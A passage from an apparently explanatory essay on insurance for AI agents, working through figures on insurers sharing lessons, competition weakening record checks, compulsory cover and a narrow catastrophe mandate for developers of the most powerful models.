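Covering many similar agents does give an insurer a reason to share lessons among their developers. In the earlier example, a lesson from one developer's near misses was worth a total of $225,000 to nine rivals, but the developer couldn't charge for it. An insurer that paid half of those rivals' losses would save $112,500 by passing the lesson on. It would gain nothing by warning developers that buy from other insurers, which may help explain why insurers tend to guard their claims data. Major cyber insurers didn't set up a company to pool their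 data until 2021.

### Competition and compulsory cover

An insurer that demands full traces may lose customers to one that doesn't. Suppose one insurer spends $20,000 checking records and charges careful developers $170,000, while a rival checks nothing and charges everyone $275,000. Careful developers choose the first insurer, and the rival loses an average of $125,000 on each careless one. Those losses should eventually force the rival to check records or leave the market. But with ten careless customers, it has a 43% chance of a year without claims, so its approach could look profitable for some time.

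When cyber insurance premiums were low and insurers were competing for customers, underwriters had little power to insist on protections such as two-factor authentication. Ransomware losses then drove premiums up abruptly in 2020 and 2021. Trout and colleagues want reinsurers and market authorities to set minimum requirements, because an insurer that imposes them alone risks losing business.

Requiring insurance would reach developers that would otherwise go without it, as the Texas rule did for oil and gas drillers. If the agent earns its developer $350,000 a year, a $400,000 premium would put a developer without records out of business. A developer with the package would pay $270,000 in total and keep $80,000. Society would still lose $70,000 a year, because the developer owes damages in only half of the incidents and compulsory insurance wouldn't compensate the victims of the other half.

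A broad mandate could also lead developers to buy the cheapest policy that satisfies the law. Lawmakers could counter this by making insurers pay victims even when the developer has lied or broken a condition of the policy. Insurers would then have a strong reason to check a developer's records before issuing a policy, since they couldn't refuse the claim later.

Trout prefers a narrow insurance mandate for the few companies that build the most powerful models. It would cover only catastrophes, encourage a specialized insurer or an industry mutual, and bar companies from using an insurer that they alone own. Few competitors could undercut a mutual's conditions, and its members would have reason to police one another because one company's disaster could damage them all. The mandate would not directly help the airline's passengers, whose losses are too small to count as a catastrophe.

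Requiring insurance for ordinary agents would only work if insurers were willing to sell it. As long as exclusions are spreading and agent policies are scarce, a requirement could effectively ban agents whose developers can't find a policy, including some with good records.
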